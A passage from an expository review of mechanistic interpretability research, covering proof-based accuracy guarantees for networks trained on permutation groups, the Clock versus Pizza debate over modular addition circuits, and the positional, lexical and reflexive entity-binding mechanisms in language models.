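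Gross and colleagues first used this proof-based method on small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Trying all 16.8 million inputs showed that their average accuracy was 99.92%, and took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. A proof that treated the network's pathways separately took only about 2²⁵ operations and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95.31%. A shorter proof took 2²¹ operations and guaranteed at least 70.2%.

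These proofs resemble an ablation that sets the unexplained parts of the network to the most harmful values possible, instead of zero or an average. This test is very strict because small unexplained errors in several places may cancel out in practice, but the proof has to assume that they add up. The resulting guarantee can be as low as 0%, which is called vacuous because it is true of any network.

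For the permutation networks, the program has four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Calculate by how much the right answer beats every other answer in the idealised network.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the input pairs for which the winning margin exceeds that limit.

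A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the limit in the third step accounts for any differences between the real weights and the idealised ones. A good result therefore requires the explanation to match the inside of the network as well as its outputs. With ρ-sets, the second step is very quick because bi-equivariance makes the margin the same for every pair, and the program has to run the idealised network only once.

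Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅. Trying every pair of inputs gave an average accuracy of 100% and took 2.20 seconds per network. The proof based on ρ-sets took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 50.4% on average. The proof based on cosets guaranteed only 0% for every network.

Almost none of the networks had a guarantee near the 50.4% average, because most were close to either 100% or 0%. When Wu and colleagues inspected the failures, they found that *a* differed between neurons or some pairs of vectors were missing, both of which depart from their account. At least one of these occurred in 45 networks. The other 55 had an average guarantee of 91.7%, which accounts for practically all of the overall average.

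The 91.7% is a fair measure of how well the account works where its assumptions hold, because the team sorted the networks by their structure, not by their guarantees. It doesn't measure how often they hold, which varies with the group. The same departures affected 48% of networks trained on permutations of four objects and 78% of those trained on the 60 even permutations of five.

The 0.75 seconds doesn't include the time spent searching for the ρ-sets, and that search was fragile enough that the team ran it several times and kept the best result. The guarantee covers only whether the right answer comes first. Attempts to prove a similar guarantee for the loss, which also depends on how confident the network is, gave no meaningful result, so the proofs don't yet support the new account if the behaviour to be explained includes confidence.

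### Did the cosets fail?

A guarantee of 0% shows that the coset account is incomplete as a basis for a proof, but it is weak evidence that the account is false. In the network that Wu and colleagues plot as an example, the idealised coset version favoured the right answers, but the margins were too small to hold under worst-case assumptions about everything the account left open, such as the exact output weights. Turning an informal explanation into a proof also takes judgement. The team that proposed the rival account wrote the coset proof, and acknowledges that some of the proof's assumptions may have been harsher than necessary.

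The evidence for cosets was also weaker than it had seemed. Stander and colleagues had altered their networks in several ways, and accuracy changed as they had predicted. Wu and colleagues made the same alterations to networks trained on addition modulo 53. The coset account cannot apply to this group, because 53 is prime and the group's only subgroups are the identity and the whole group.

| Alteration | Accuracy on S₅ | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
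|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the left and right inputs' embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the signs on one side | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs on both sides | 100% | 99.69% |
| Use the absolute value instead of ReLU | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every change went in the same direction in both groups. Stander and colleagues had found it especially telling that replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss, because composition by representations doesn't predict this drop. But the loss also fell in the networks that cannot use cosets. The ρ-set formula explains the effect on S₅. ReLU(s) equals s/2 + |s|/2, and the s/2 terms cancel across all the pairs, so the replacement roughly doubles the logits.

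These alterations could have refuted the coset account, but their failure to do so did little to support it over a rival. A high guarantee from a compact proof is better evidence for an explanation, because it is hard to get unless the explanation is largely correct, but a low guarantee has many possible causes and so does little to refute one.

Another of Stander and colleagues' findings does distinguish between the two older explanations. Neurons concentrated on the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 81.4%, but neurons whose subgroups were only of the same type had an average correlation of −0.2%, even though they often shared a representation. Composition by representations gives no reason to expect this difference. With the five vectors above, the ρ-set formula gives a correlation of 100% between neurons for the same pair of vectors and about −4% on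 average between neurons for different pairs. The new explanation therefore also accounts for the best evidence for cosets.

### What became of the older explanations?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite the two older explanations as an example of apparently valid but inconsistent accounts, and ask how researchers should choose between them. (Jaburi also worked on the ρ-set account.) The observations behind the two explanations were consistent, since the same neurons can use a single representation and be constant on cosets. The conflict came from what each team added to its observations. Chughtai and colleagues added a matrix product that the circuit only approximates, while Stander and colleagues added the claim that the representations were merely a by-product of the cosets. That claim fails because being constant on cosets doesn't confine a neuron to a single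 representation.

In the 55 networks without detected departures, the new account absorbs both sets of observations. The observations are true, but they follow from the formula, so they are unnecessary as separate explanations of why the network answers correctly. Replacing the trained weights in those networks with the idealised ones lowered the loss in every case, which further supports this.

Both older descriptions also hold in the other 45 networks, as they did in every network that Wu and colleagues examined, but the new account of how the neurons combine does not. The older ones don't explain this either. We know only that the neurons in these networks have the two properties reported earlier, so neither older description has been superseded there. Wu and colleagues suspect that the networks with missing pairs approximate the full sum, much as a numerical integral does, but they haven't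 shown it.

Later work has strengthened the new account's claim about representations more than its claim about cosets. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that training a similar network almost always drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation (together with its mirror image, if it has a separate one). They also prove that the neuron's numbers take the form a · ρ(g)b, and that its output weights line up with its input numbers as Wu and colleagues had observed. The theorem applies to any finite group, but it assumes that neurons square their sums instead of using ReLU and that the network trains on every possible pair. It doesn't require b to belong to a small set of vectors that the group shuffles, and without that requirement a neuron need not be constant on cosets.

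Composition by representations is also still used. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) extends it to multiplication modulo n, which isn't a group because some numbers have no inverse. The paper finds that composition by representations accounts for a substantial part of a transformer's logits when applied separately to different portions of the inputs. This is a reasonable use of an approximation with known limits, and nobody has yet worked out the equivalent of ρ-sets for that task.

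Extending the proofs to larger networks has been harder. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) identifies the main bottleneck as writing each proof by hand, and proposes generating proofs from a crosscoder, which breaks down activations at many layers into a shared set of features. On small language models, the method gave meaningful guarantees for single MLP layers but not for a whole model, because the errors from interacting features were too large.

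No one knows how to predict which representations a network will learn either, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists this as an open problem. He and colleagues found that neurons in their networks tend to settle on representations of higher dimension, because random starting weights contain more of them. Dimension can't explain why the networks on S₅ prefer the standard representation to its sign-reversed counterpart, since both have four dimensions. The two do differ in how many neurons a complete circuit needs. This difference matches the observed frequencies, but it has not yet been proved to explain them.

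## Can two different circuits turn out to be one?

In the permutation networks, a newer explanation incorporated most of what two older ones got right. A dispute over a simpler group, the integers from 0 to n − 1 under addition modulo n, may end differently. In 2023, researchers distinguished two circuits for this addition, the Clock and the Pizza. In 2025, another team argued that both kinds of network work the same way. If so, the two circuits are the same and neither supersedes the other.

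Adding modulo n means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by n, so with n = 59, adding 40 and 30 gives 11. The main networks in the dispute are single-layer transformers that take two numbers, a and b, and output a logit for each of the 59 possible answers, c.

### Adding angles and adding vectors

A network first turns each number into a vector, its embedding, and training often arranges these vectors around circles. On a circle with frequency f, the numbers a and b sit at the angles α = 2πfa/n and β = 2πfb/n, so their embeddings are

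E(a) = (cos α, sin α) and E(b) = (cos β, sin β).

With f = 1, the numbers go round the circle in order, like the hours on a clock face. With f = 17 and n = 59, each number sits 17/59 of a turn past the one before, so neighbours on the circle differ by 7. A network usually learns several circles with different frequencies and adds the logits they produce.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, gave the name Clock to an algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had already found in an ordinary transformer. It adds the angles, much as we work out that three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. The network computes the point

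(cos(α + β), sin(α + β)),

and the logit for a candidate c is cos(α + β − γ), where γ = 2πfc/n. This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The network has to multiply to get there, because cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β. Attention offers a way to do this, since a head multiplies the information from each token by a weight that itself depends on the tokens.

The Pizza adds the embeddings as vectors:

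E(a) + E(b) = 2 cos((α − β)/2) · (cos((α + β)/2), sin((α + β)/2)).

The sum lies on a line at half the angle α + β, so the network still has to double the angle. Absolute values are enough for this, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and a pair of ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. The logit for c is then roughly

|cos((α − β)/2)| · cos(α + β − γ).

The name comes from the way the lines for the different answers cut a disc into slices. The network has to find the slice that contains the midpoint of the two embeddings.

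The two logit formulas differ only in the factor at the front, which is half the length of the vector sum. That length is 2|cos(πf(a − b)/n)|. With n = 59 and f = 1, it is 2 when a = b, but only about 0.05 when a = 0 and b = 29, because the two vectors point in almost opposite directions. Unlike a Clock network's signal, a Pizza network's signal therefore depends on the distance between the inputs. Other frequencies compensate where the signal is weak. On the circle with f = 17, for example, the sum for 0 and 29 has a length of about 0.87. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one of its circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, but with three circles it was 91.4%.

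### Telling a Clock from a Pizza

Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers. One had ordinary trained attention, and the other had constant attention, which gives both inputs the same weight whatever they are. Two measurements separated them:

- Gradient symmetricity measures whether a small change to E(a) would affect the logits in the same way as the same change to E(b). It was 99% with constant attention and 33% with trained attention. Adding vectors makes the two effects equal, but the Clock's products generally don't.
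- Distance irrelevance compares how much the correct logit varies among pairs that are the same distance apart with how much it varies among all pairs. A value near 0 means that the distance almost fixes the logit. It was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with trained attention.

"The Clock and the Pizza" concludes that the network with constant attention used the Pizza algorithm and the one with standard attention used the Clock algorithm. As the mix of the two kinds of attention changed, the networks switched fairly sharply from one algorithm to the other, though some may have used both.

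A transformer with constant attention passes on little except the sum of the two embeddings, so we would expect it to add vectors. The claim that the other transformer adds angles needed more evidence.

Even for the Pizza, the pattern in the logits turned out to be a poor guide to the algorithm. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) worked out how the neurons of a constant-attention network double the angle. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to an estimate of the area under a curve, and the exact area is proportional to cos(α + β − γ). In the paper's main network, the estimate was within 3 to 5% of the exact value. The Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in that network's logits, and the Pizza formula only 86%.

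The cause was a weaker signal in the same neurons at twice their main frequency. It adds a term proportional to

−cos(α − β) · cos(α + β − γ),

which is most helpful where the vector sum is shortest. For 0 and 29 on the circle with f = 1, the Pizza's factor is about 0.03, but −cos(α − β) is almost 1. Zhong and colleagues had noticed these extra circles and judged them unimportant. Their own comparison, in which the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the Clock formula 75%, used one circle at a time and so left this correction out. A network can evidently add vectors and still produce logits much like a Clock's.

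### One disc in both networks

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, grouped the neurons by frequency and recorded each neuron's preactivation (its value before ReLU) for all 3,481 pairs of inputs. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions that account for most of the variation, to see what shape each group traced out.

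They assumed that each preactivation has the form

cos(α + φ) + cos(β + ψ),

where φ and ψ are fixed phases that differ from neuron to neuron. The same core team had proposed this model, the simple neuron, earlier that year. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that it fitted the first layer of transformers and plain networks well, and that networks usually stayed accurate when the fitted curves replaced the real neurons.

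Their theorem describes what a group of simple neurons can represent if the two phases follow the same distribution. If φ = ψ in every neuron, the preactivation expands to

(cos α + cos β) cos φ − (sin α + sin β) sin φ.

If the phases match, every neuron in the group is a mixture of the same two numbers, the coordinates of E(a) + E(b). Plotted for all pairs of inputs, these numbers fill a disc. If the phases differ, the group needs four numbers, the coordinates of E(a) and E(b) separately. These trace out a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one circle for each input. Neither case can produce the Clock's single circle.

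The theorem is weaker evidence against the Clock than it sounds, because it assumes that each neuron responds to a function of a plus a function of b. That assumption already rules out the Clock, since a neuron that received the added angles would respond to cos(α + β), which can't be written as such a sum. The case against the Clock therefore depends on whether the neurons actually fit the assumption.

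There is good evidence that the "Clock" and "Pizza" circuits are the same. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded one network of each type that the 2023 team had published, and examined a group of neurons from each. In both, two principal components carried more than 99% of the variance, and the plots showed the disc expected from vector addition. The Clock's neurons were also most active when a and b were close together, which had been thought to identify a Pizza. By contrast, a network that received the two embeddings side by side, without adding them or using attention, had four components with about 25% of the variance each, as expected for a torus.

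They then trained 703 networks of each architecture and noted which pair of inputs activated each neuron most. If a neuron's two phases are equal, that pair should have a = b. They compared the resulting distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become easier to tell apart. They also repeated the comparison with the centre of each neuron's activity in place of its peak:

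| Architectures compared | Peak | Centre |
|---|---|---|
| Constant and trained attention | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| Constant attention and plain vector addition | 0.097 | 0.058 |
| Trained attention and plain vector addition | 0.124 | 0.069 |
| Trained attention and side-by-side inputs | 0.172 | 0.195 |
| Constant attention and side-by-side inputs | 0.199 | 0.213 |

A figure caption in the paper gives slightly different values for the two transformers, 0.024 and 0.018, but the order is the same. The transformers resemble each other more than either resembles anything else, but the difference between them is statistically significant. Trained attention is a little further from vector addition, as the 2023 account would lead us to expect.

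### Does the same first layer mean the same algorithm?

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the two transformers "implement the same algorithm". But an algorithm also includes the steps after the disc forms, and two networks could process the same disc differently. The shape alone is weak evidence, since many different computations could produce a disc. The evidence here is stronger because the formula also specifies where on the disc each pair of inputs should fall.

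The gradients give the best reason to doubt that the two circuits are one. If a network's logits depended only on E(a) + E(b), its gradient symmetricity would be 100%, but Zhong and colleagues' Clock had 33%. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated the measure over every combination of inputs and answers, the discrepancy between the two transformers was 0.775, which they labelled a "very strong difference" in their table. The discrepancy in distance irrelevance was 0.208. Neither measure separates the circuits cleanly, since some individual networks were impossible to classify by either, but gradient symmetricity clearly detects a difference that the first-layer comparison misses.

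That something is probably a small amount of multiplication. In the trained-attention transformer, a few first-layer neurons respond to the sum of the two angles as well as to each angle separately. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe attention here as a weak non-linearity, too weak to turn all the neurons into Clock neurons. It's hard to say how much this contributes to the answer. A component with under 1% of the variance can still matter, and gradients also reflect sensitivity to tiny changes in the embeddings that never occur in use. A more direct test would be to remove everything except the disc from the trained-attention network, then check whether it still answers correctly and whether its logits still depend so little on distance.

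The Clock formula also describes later stages of both networks. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a shorter 2025 paper by the same team, reports Pizza neurons in the first layer of both transformers and Clock-like terms in their later layers and logits. For deeper networks, the team distinguished circles from discs by counting the holes in the shape at each layer, since only a circle has one. Across 100 networks of each kind and depth, both transformers mostly had discs in the first layer and a mixture of discs and circles afterwards, with fewer discs under trained attention. The method tends to miss small holes, so some of the apparent discs were rings.

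Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Zhong and colleagues (2023) defined the Pizza by the distance factor in its logits, and said explicitly that the circuit producing it was not the defining feature. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) identify the Pizza with the vector sum in the first layer. A network that adds vectors and then corrects for the distance factor is therefore a Pizza under the second definition but not the first.

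The claim that attention adds the angles before the neurons receive them looks refuted, not superseded, for the networks examined so far. The Clock formula still describes the logits, and it even fits some constant-attention networks better than the Pizza formula does. So the two transformers share most of one mechanism, but differ in how much attention multiplies and perhaps in how well later steps correct for distance. These conclusions apply only to networks with circular embeddings, and just 34% of the one-layer transformers in Zhong and colleagues' experiments passed a strict test for such embeddings.

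### The approximate Chinese remainder theorem

A more abstract description covers the side-by-side networks too. The Chinese remainder theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder picks out a coset, and the answer is the only number in both cosets. This can't work directly for 59, which is prime and so has no useful cosets.

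McCracken and colleagues propose that the networks instead use approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on one of the circles. Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network had circles with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Suppose the right answer is 10. The number 17 is next to 10 on the first circle, so the Clock formula gives it a score of 0.99 out of 1 there. But it is far from 10 on the other two circles, where it scores −0.62 and 0.19. Its total is about 0.56, compared with 3 for the right answer.

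This account explains why networks need so few circles. McCracken and colleagues prove that if a network's frequencies are random, a number of them proportional to log n is, with high probability, enough to separate the right answer clearly from the rest. In trained networks of both kinds, the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically with n. With n = 66, which does have exact cosets, the networks also tended to learn the frequencies that use them.

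The account leaves out how a network gets from two inputs to a score on each circle, which is what the Clock and Pizza dispute is about. The proof assumes logits of the Clock's form, with no distance factor. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a graph search method, which programmers can implement in several ways, and they still describe Pizza and Clock circuits as "very different" implementations. Sharing an algorithm therefore couldn't show that the two circuits were one, and the team needed the later study of the first layer to argue that they were.

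"Approximate coset" is also a broad term. Any neuron that follows a wave is active on some stretch of its circle, and every such function meets the definition, as the proof states. The account's content therefore comes from the evidence that the neurons follow waves. McCracken and colleagues suggest that approximate cosets could also unify modular addition with the permutation networks. But they rely on the claim that the coset explanation had refuted composition by representations in those networks, and according to the later ρ-set account, both explanations were partly right.

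The same worry applies to the hypothesis by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues that all their architectures compute one map from a torus to a circle. They point out that adding the two halves of the torus's coordinates gives the disc. But that step loses information, since pairs with different sums almost coincide near the centre of the disc. Any network that places its inputs on circles and adds them correctly also has to get from pairs of points to single points somehow, so at that level, saying two networks share an algorithm is close to saying they do the same task.

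### The labels in 2026

Papers from 2026 have mostly kept the names Clock and Pizza. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, cites the two circuits as evidence that one task can have several solutions. It also credits the approximate Chinese remainder account with unifying them.

Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, still test for the Pizza as a separate algorithm. They trained networks to add modulo 31 with many different learning rules. Each formula explained 81% of the variance in artificial logits made from the other, so a good fit to one does little to exclude the other. They therefore added Pizza terms to the Clock terms, which improved the fit by at most 0.12 percentage points, compared with 19 for artificial Pizza logits. Distance irrelevance in the main networks was also between 0.976 and 0.990, and they concluded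 that none of the learning rules produced a Pizza.

Their networks have no attention and receive the two inputs side by side, the arrangement that produced a torus in the 2025 experiments. The absence of a Pizza therefore fits the 2025 account. It fits the 2023 account less well, because Zhong and colleagues expected the Pizza to be more common in networks that can't easily multiply. The result doesn't settle whether the two transformers differ, since these networks have no attention of either kind. It does show that the labels have shifted in meaning, because a network in these tests counts as a Clock based on the pattern in its logits, even if it has no attention to multiply with.

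## What if several mechanisms produce the behaviour together?

The Clock and the Pizza may turn out to be largely the same circuit. Conversely, researchers can look for a single mechanism and find several working at once. For example, a language model told that Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie can answer the question "Who loves pie?" The usual explanation was that the model finds the answer by its position in the list. This works well for two or three pairs, but in longer lists the model also relies on two other mechanisms.

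Linking "Ann" to "pie" is called entity binding (the entities here are the people and the foods). In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2024) found that a model's activations contain vectors that mark two entities as belonging together. Other studies found that the model could use a pair's place in the list to find one entity from the other, though the evidence was weaker for lists of seven pairs.

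### Three ways to find Ann

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, distinguish three mechanisms by what the model has worked out when it reaches the end of the question:

- **Positional:** the model has the number of the pair that contains "pie", which is 2, and retrieves the person in pair 2.
- **Lexical:** the model has the word "pie" and looks for the entity bound to it.
- **Reflexive:** the model has a pointer to "Ann", which is a signal that originally came from "Ann" and directs attention back there.

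The reflexive mechanism sounds circular, because the model seems to need the answer before it can look it up. But these models read from left to right, so each position can receive information only from earlier ones. For the question "What does Ann love?", the lexical mechanism is enough. "Pie" comes after "Ann" in the list, so its position can carry a record of "Ann", and the model can search for that record. For "Who loves pie?", the answer is at the position of "Ann", which comes before "pie" and so can't carry any record of it. The reflexive mechanism gets round this in three steps:

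1. When the model reads "pie" in the list, it copies a pointer to "Ann" into that position.
2. When it reads "pie" in the question, it attends to the earlier "pie" and picks up the pointer.
3. The pointer moves to the last token, and the model follows it to "Ann".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this route in a 2-billion-parameter model, using questions whose answer came first in its pair. When they stopped the word in the question from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token just after it, accuracy fell to 6%. When the answer came last in its pair, accuracy was still 90% even after they stopped that word from attending to any of the entities in the list. This fits the lexical mechanism, which needs only the word itself.

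### Inputs on which the mechanisms disagree

On an ordinary prompt all three mechanisms lead to the right answer, so we can't tell from a correct answer which one the model used. Ablation is also awkward here because all three signals arrive in the residual stream at the last token. Ablation with exclusion could separate induction heads from function vector heads because they were mostly different heads.

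Gur-Arieh and colleagues instead built pairs of prompts on which the mechanisms disagree. One of their examples uses these two lists:

| | Original prompt | Altered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Pair 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Pair 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Pair 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Right answer | tea | pie |

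They ran the model on the altered prompt, saved its state at the last token just before it retrieved the answer, and copied that state into a run on the original prompt. The model's answer then depends on which signal it follows:

- With the positional mechanism, the copied signal is "pair 2", and the answer is "jam".
- With the lexical mechanism, the copied signal is "Ann", and the answer is "ale".
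- With the reflexive mechanism, the copied signal is a pointer to "pie", and the answer is "pie".
- If the copied state has no effect, the answer is still "tea".

This method separates rival explanations well because each predicts a different answer before the experiment, and all of the predictions could fail. Comparing overall fit is often a much weaker test. The Clock and Pizza formulas, for example, each fit the other's logits fairly well. The paired prompts also leave every part of the network running, so no backup has to compensate for a missing component. Because the three signals can point to any position in the list, a preference for one position can't be mistaken for a mechanism.

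"Pie" is also the right answer to the altered prompt, so the experiment might have copied a finished answer. To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced "pie" in the altered prompt with "cod", which appears nowhere in the original. A copied answer would have made the model say "cod", but the model didn't say it. It did say "cod" when they copied the state from one layer later, so nothing generally prevented it from naming foods that weren't in the list. The earlier state therefore contained a pointer to a word that the original prompt lacked.

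### What happens in a long list?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from three families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did two of the ten binding tasks, and two models did all ten. The lists had 3 to 20 groups of two or three entities that belong together, such as a musician, a genre and an instrument.

In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism almost fully determined the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers. The pattern was similar across models and tasks, and the middle became harder as the number of groups grew. Padding shorter lists with filler sentences to the length of a 20-group list changed the results only slightly, so the difficulty comes mainly from the number of groups, not the number of words.

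The 20% is the share of answers that matched the positional prediction exactly when the experiment set the three signals against one another. In an ordinary prompt the signals agree, and when Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional signal agree with one of the others, the model consistently gave the answer they both pointed to. The figure leaves out near misses. Many of the answers that no mechanism predicted came from groups close to the one the positional signal pointed to. So position still influences the answer in the middle of a list, but it identifies a neighbourhood instead of a single group.

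### One formula for three mechanisms

To describe how the signals combine, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote a formula for the score Yᵢ that the model gives to the candidate in group i:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ(i_P)²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, so the positional signal also gives some support to nearby groups. The curve's width, σ, is a quadratic function of the place in the list. The term 1{i = i_L} is 1 for the group the lexical signal points to and 0 for every other group, and the reflexive term works the same way. The weights w set the strength of each signal, and the lexical and reflexive weights can vary with the place in the list.

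With 20 groups, the three signals can point to 8,000 combinations of places. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran 150 interventions for each combination and averaged the model's probabilities over the candidates. They fitted the formula to 70% of these averages and kept 15% for the final test. Their score is one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, so a score of 1 means the formula and the model agree perfectly.

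The table gives the scores for the 2-billion-parameter model on the music task, which uses sentences such as "Mary performed pop music on the guitar". The first entity is the person, the middle one the genre and the last the instrument.

| Version of the formula | Question about the first entity | Middle entity | Last entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
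| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without either (blurred position alone) | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Exact position alone | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Uniform guess | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula averages 0.95, while exact position alone averages 0.44, below the 0.50 for a uniform guess. That comparison understates how much position explains, because the exact version puts all its probability on a single group and so scores badly even when the model picks an adjacent one. Blurred position alone averages about 0.76. The older account wrongly treated position as exact and as the only signal. Correcting only the second mistake, by adding the other two mechanisms to an exact position, gives about 0.85.

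Which mechanism the formula can omit with little loss depends on which entity the question is about. For the first entity, removing the lexical term lowers the score by only 0.01, or not at all if the reflexive term has already been removed. For the last entity, the reflexive term adds only 0.02 with the lexical term in place and 0.01 without it. For the middle entity, both terms improve the score.

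This is what we would expect from a model that reads left to right. The questions mention both of the other entities in the group. If the answer comes first, both of them follow it, so the model can't have recorded either one at the answer's position. If it comes last, both come before it and the lexical mechanism is enough. If it is in the middle, one comes before it and one after. Removing a term from a formula is weaker evidence than removing a mechanism from a network, so it helps that the architecture gives an independent reason to expect the same pattern.

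The weights differ between models. In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, removing the reflexive term for questions about the first entity lowered the score only from 0.94 to 0.86, so position mattered more. The formula also simplifies how the signals interact by just adding the three terms together. In the experiments, a lexical signal grew stronger when it pointed close to the positional one and weaker when it pointed close to the reflexive one.

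The experiments show more about what the signals contain than about which components carry them, because the main intervention replaces the model's whole state at the last token. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) have started to locate the signals by looking for the directions inside attention heads that encode binding.

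### Giving each algorithm its own inputs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues took the idea of merging several causal models into one from *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025). That paper deals with a slightly different situation, in which each algorithm describes the network well on some inputs and badly on others.

Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. One possible algorithm adds the first two numbers and then the third. Suppose the original problem is 4 + 2 + 8 and the altered one is 3 + 9 + 7. If part of the network holds the sum of the first two numbers, copying its activations from the altered run into the original should replace 6 with 12, and the answer should become 12 + 8 = 20. The early layers held the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 the network held only the total.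 In the layers between, every algorithm with a partial sum passed some of these tests and failed others.

A score of 70% on such tests is hard to interpret, because the algorithm could be right about most inputs or misleading about all of them. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) dealt with this by searching for the largest set of inputs on which an algorithm passed every test. Pîslar and colleagues found that too rigid, since a single failure counts as total failure. Their method accepts a chosen level of faithfulness and divides the inputs between several algorithms:

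1. For each algorithm, test every pair of inputs in both directions. The pair scores 1 if both swaps give the predicted answer, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does.
2. Starting with the inputs that do best overall, build up the largest set the procedure can find whose average score stays above the chosen threshold.
3. Give that set to the algorithm that can cover the most inputs, and repeat with the inputs that are left.
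4. Leave any remaining inputs to a "trivial" model, which gives the right output but makes no claim about the steps in between.

An explanation's strength is the share of inputs it doesn't assign to the trivial model. Strength trades off against faithfulness. An explanation that assigns every input to the trivial model is perfectly faithful but explains nothing, while one that applies a single algorithm to every input is strong but may often be wrong.

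Combining algorithms improves the trade-off between coverage and faithfulness. On a logic task with 64 possible inputs, single algorithms covered at most half of the inputs at 100% faithfulness, while some combinations covered 75% or 88%. At 80% faithfulness, combinations had no advantage because single algorithms already covered every input.

These coverage figures are a little too high, because the method uses the same swaps to assign inputs to an algorithm and to measure how faithful the algorithm is on them, and it never scores swaps between inputs assigned to different algorithms. The inputs assigned to an algorithm also don't have to share any property that a person could state. We could use a division such as "small numbers one way, large numbers another" to make predictions about new inputs, but not a list of the inputs on which an algorithm succeeded.

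The entity-binding formula lets all three mechanisms act on the same input and varies only their weights. It therefore describes mechanisms working together, whereas a division of the inputs assigns each input to a single algorithm.

### When does a second explanation repay its cost?

A formula with more terms will usually fit better, so a better fit alone doesn't justify adding a mechanism. Inference to the best explanation doesn't help either, because its usual form requires choosing exactly one explanation. *Conjunctive Explanations and Inference to the Best Explanation* (2019) points out that this works badly when explanations are better together than apart.

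Schupbach and Glass, whose earlier work measured how far hypotheses compete, later turned to the question of when to accept two at once. Glass and Schupbach, in *Conjunctive Explanations*, start from the fact that two hypotheses together can never be more probable than one of them alone. If probability were all that mattered, we would never add a second explanation. If we cared only about making the evidence less surprising, we would add almost anything that helped. They balance the two with a measure proposed by the statistician I. J. Good:

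E(e, h) = log( Pr(e | h) / Pr(e) ) + ½ log Pr(h),

where e is what we want to explain and h is the explanation. The first term rewards h for making e more probable, and the second penalises h for being improbable. If we already accept h₁, adding h₂ gives a better explanation when

log( Pr(e | h₁ & h₂) / Pr(e | h₁) ) > log( 1 / Pr(h₂ | h₁ & e) ).

The left side is how much less surprising e becomes, and the right side is the penalty for the extra claim, which is small if h₁ and e already make h₂ likely.

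In one of their examples, Smith dies of anaphylactic shock after Jones puts peanut oil in his drink. Suppose that one person in 100 has a nut allergy, and that the oil kills 90% of people with the allergy and nobody else. Smith's death has a probability of 0.009 given the oil alone and 0.9 given the oil and an allergy, so adding the allergy to the explanation makes the death 100 times more probable. Given the death, adding the allergy also doesn't make the explanation any less probable, because the death and the oil together already imply that Smith was allergic.

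An irrelevant addition always fails the test, because it brings a penalty and no gain. An addition also fails if h₁ already makes e certain, since there is nothing left to gain. Similarly, in short lists, if the pair's position already predicts nearly every answer, adding the lexical and reflexive mechanisms can't improve the explanation much. The gain from adding them starts to outweigh the penalty in long lists, where position alone leaves many answers unexplained.

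By Bayes' theorem, the condition can be written more simply as

Pr(h₂ | h₁ & e)² > Pr(h₂ | h₁).

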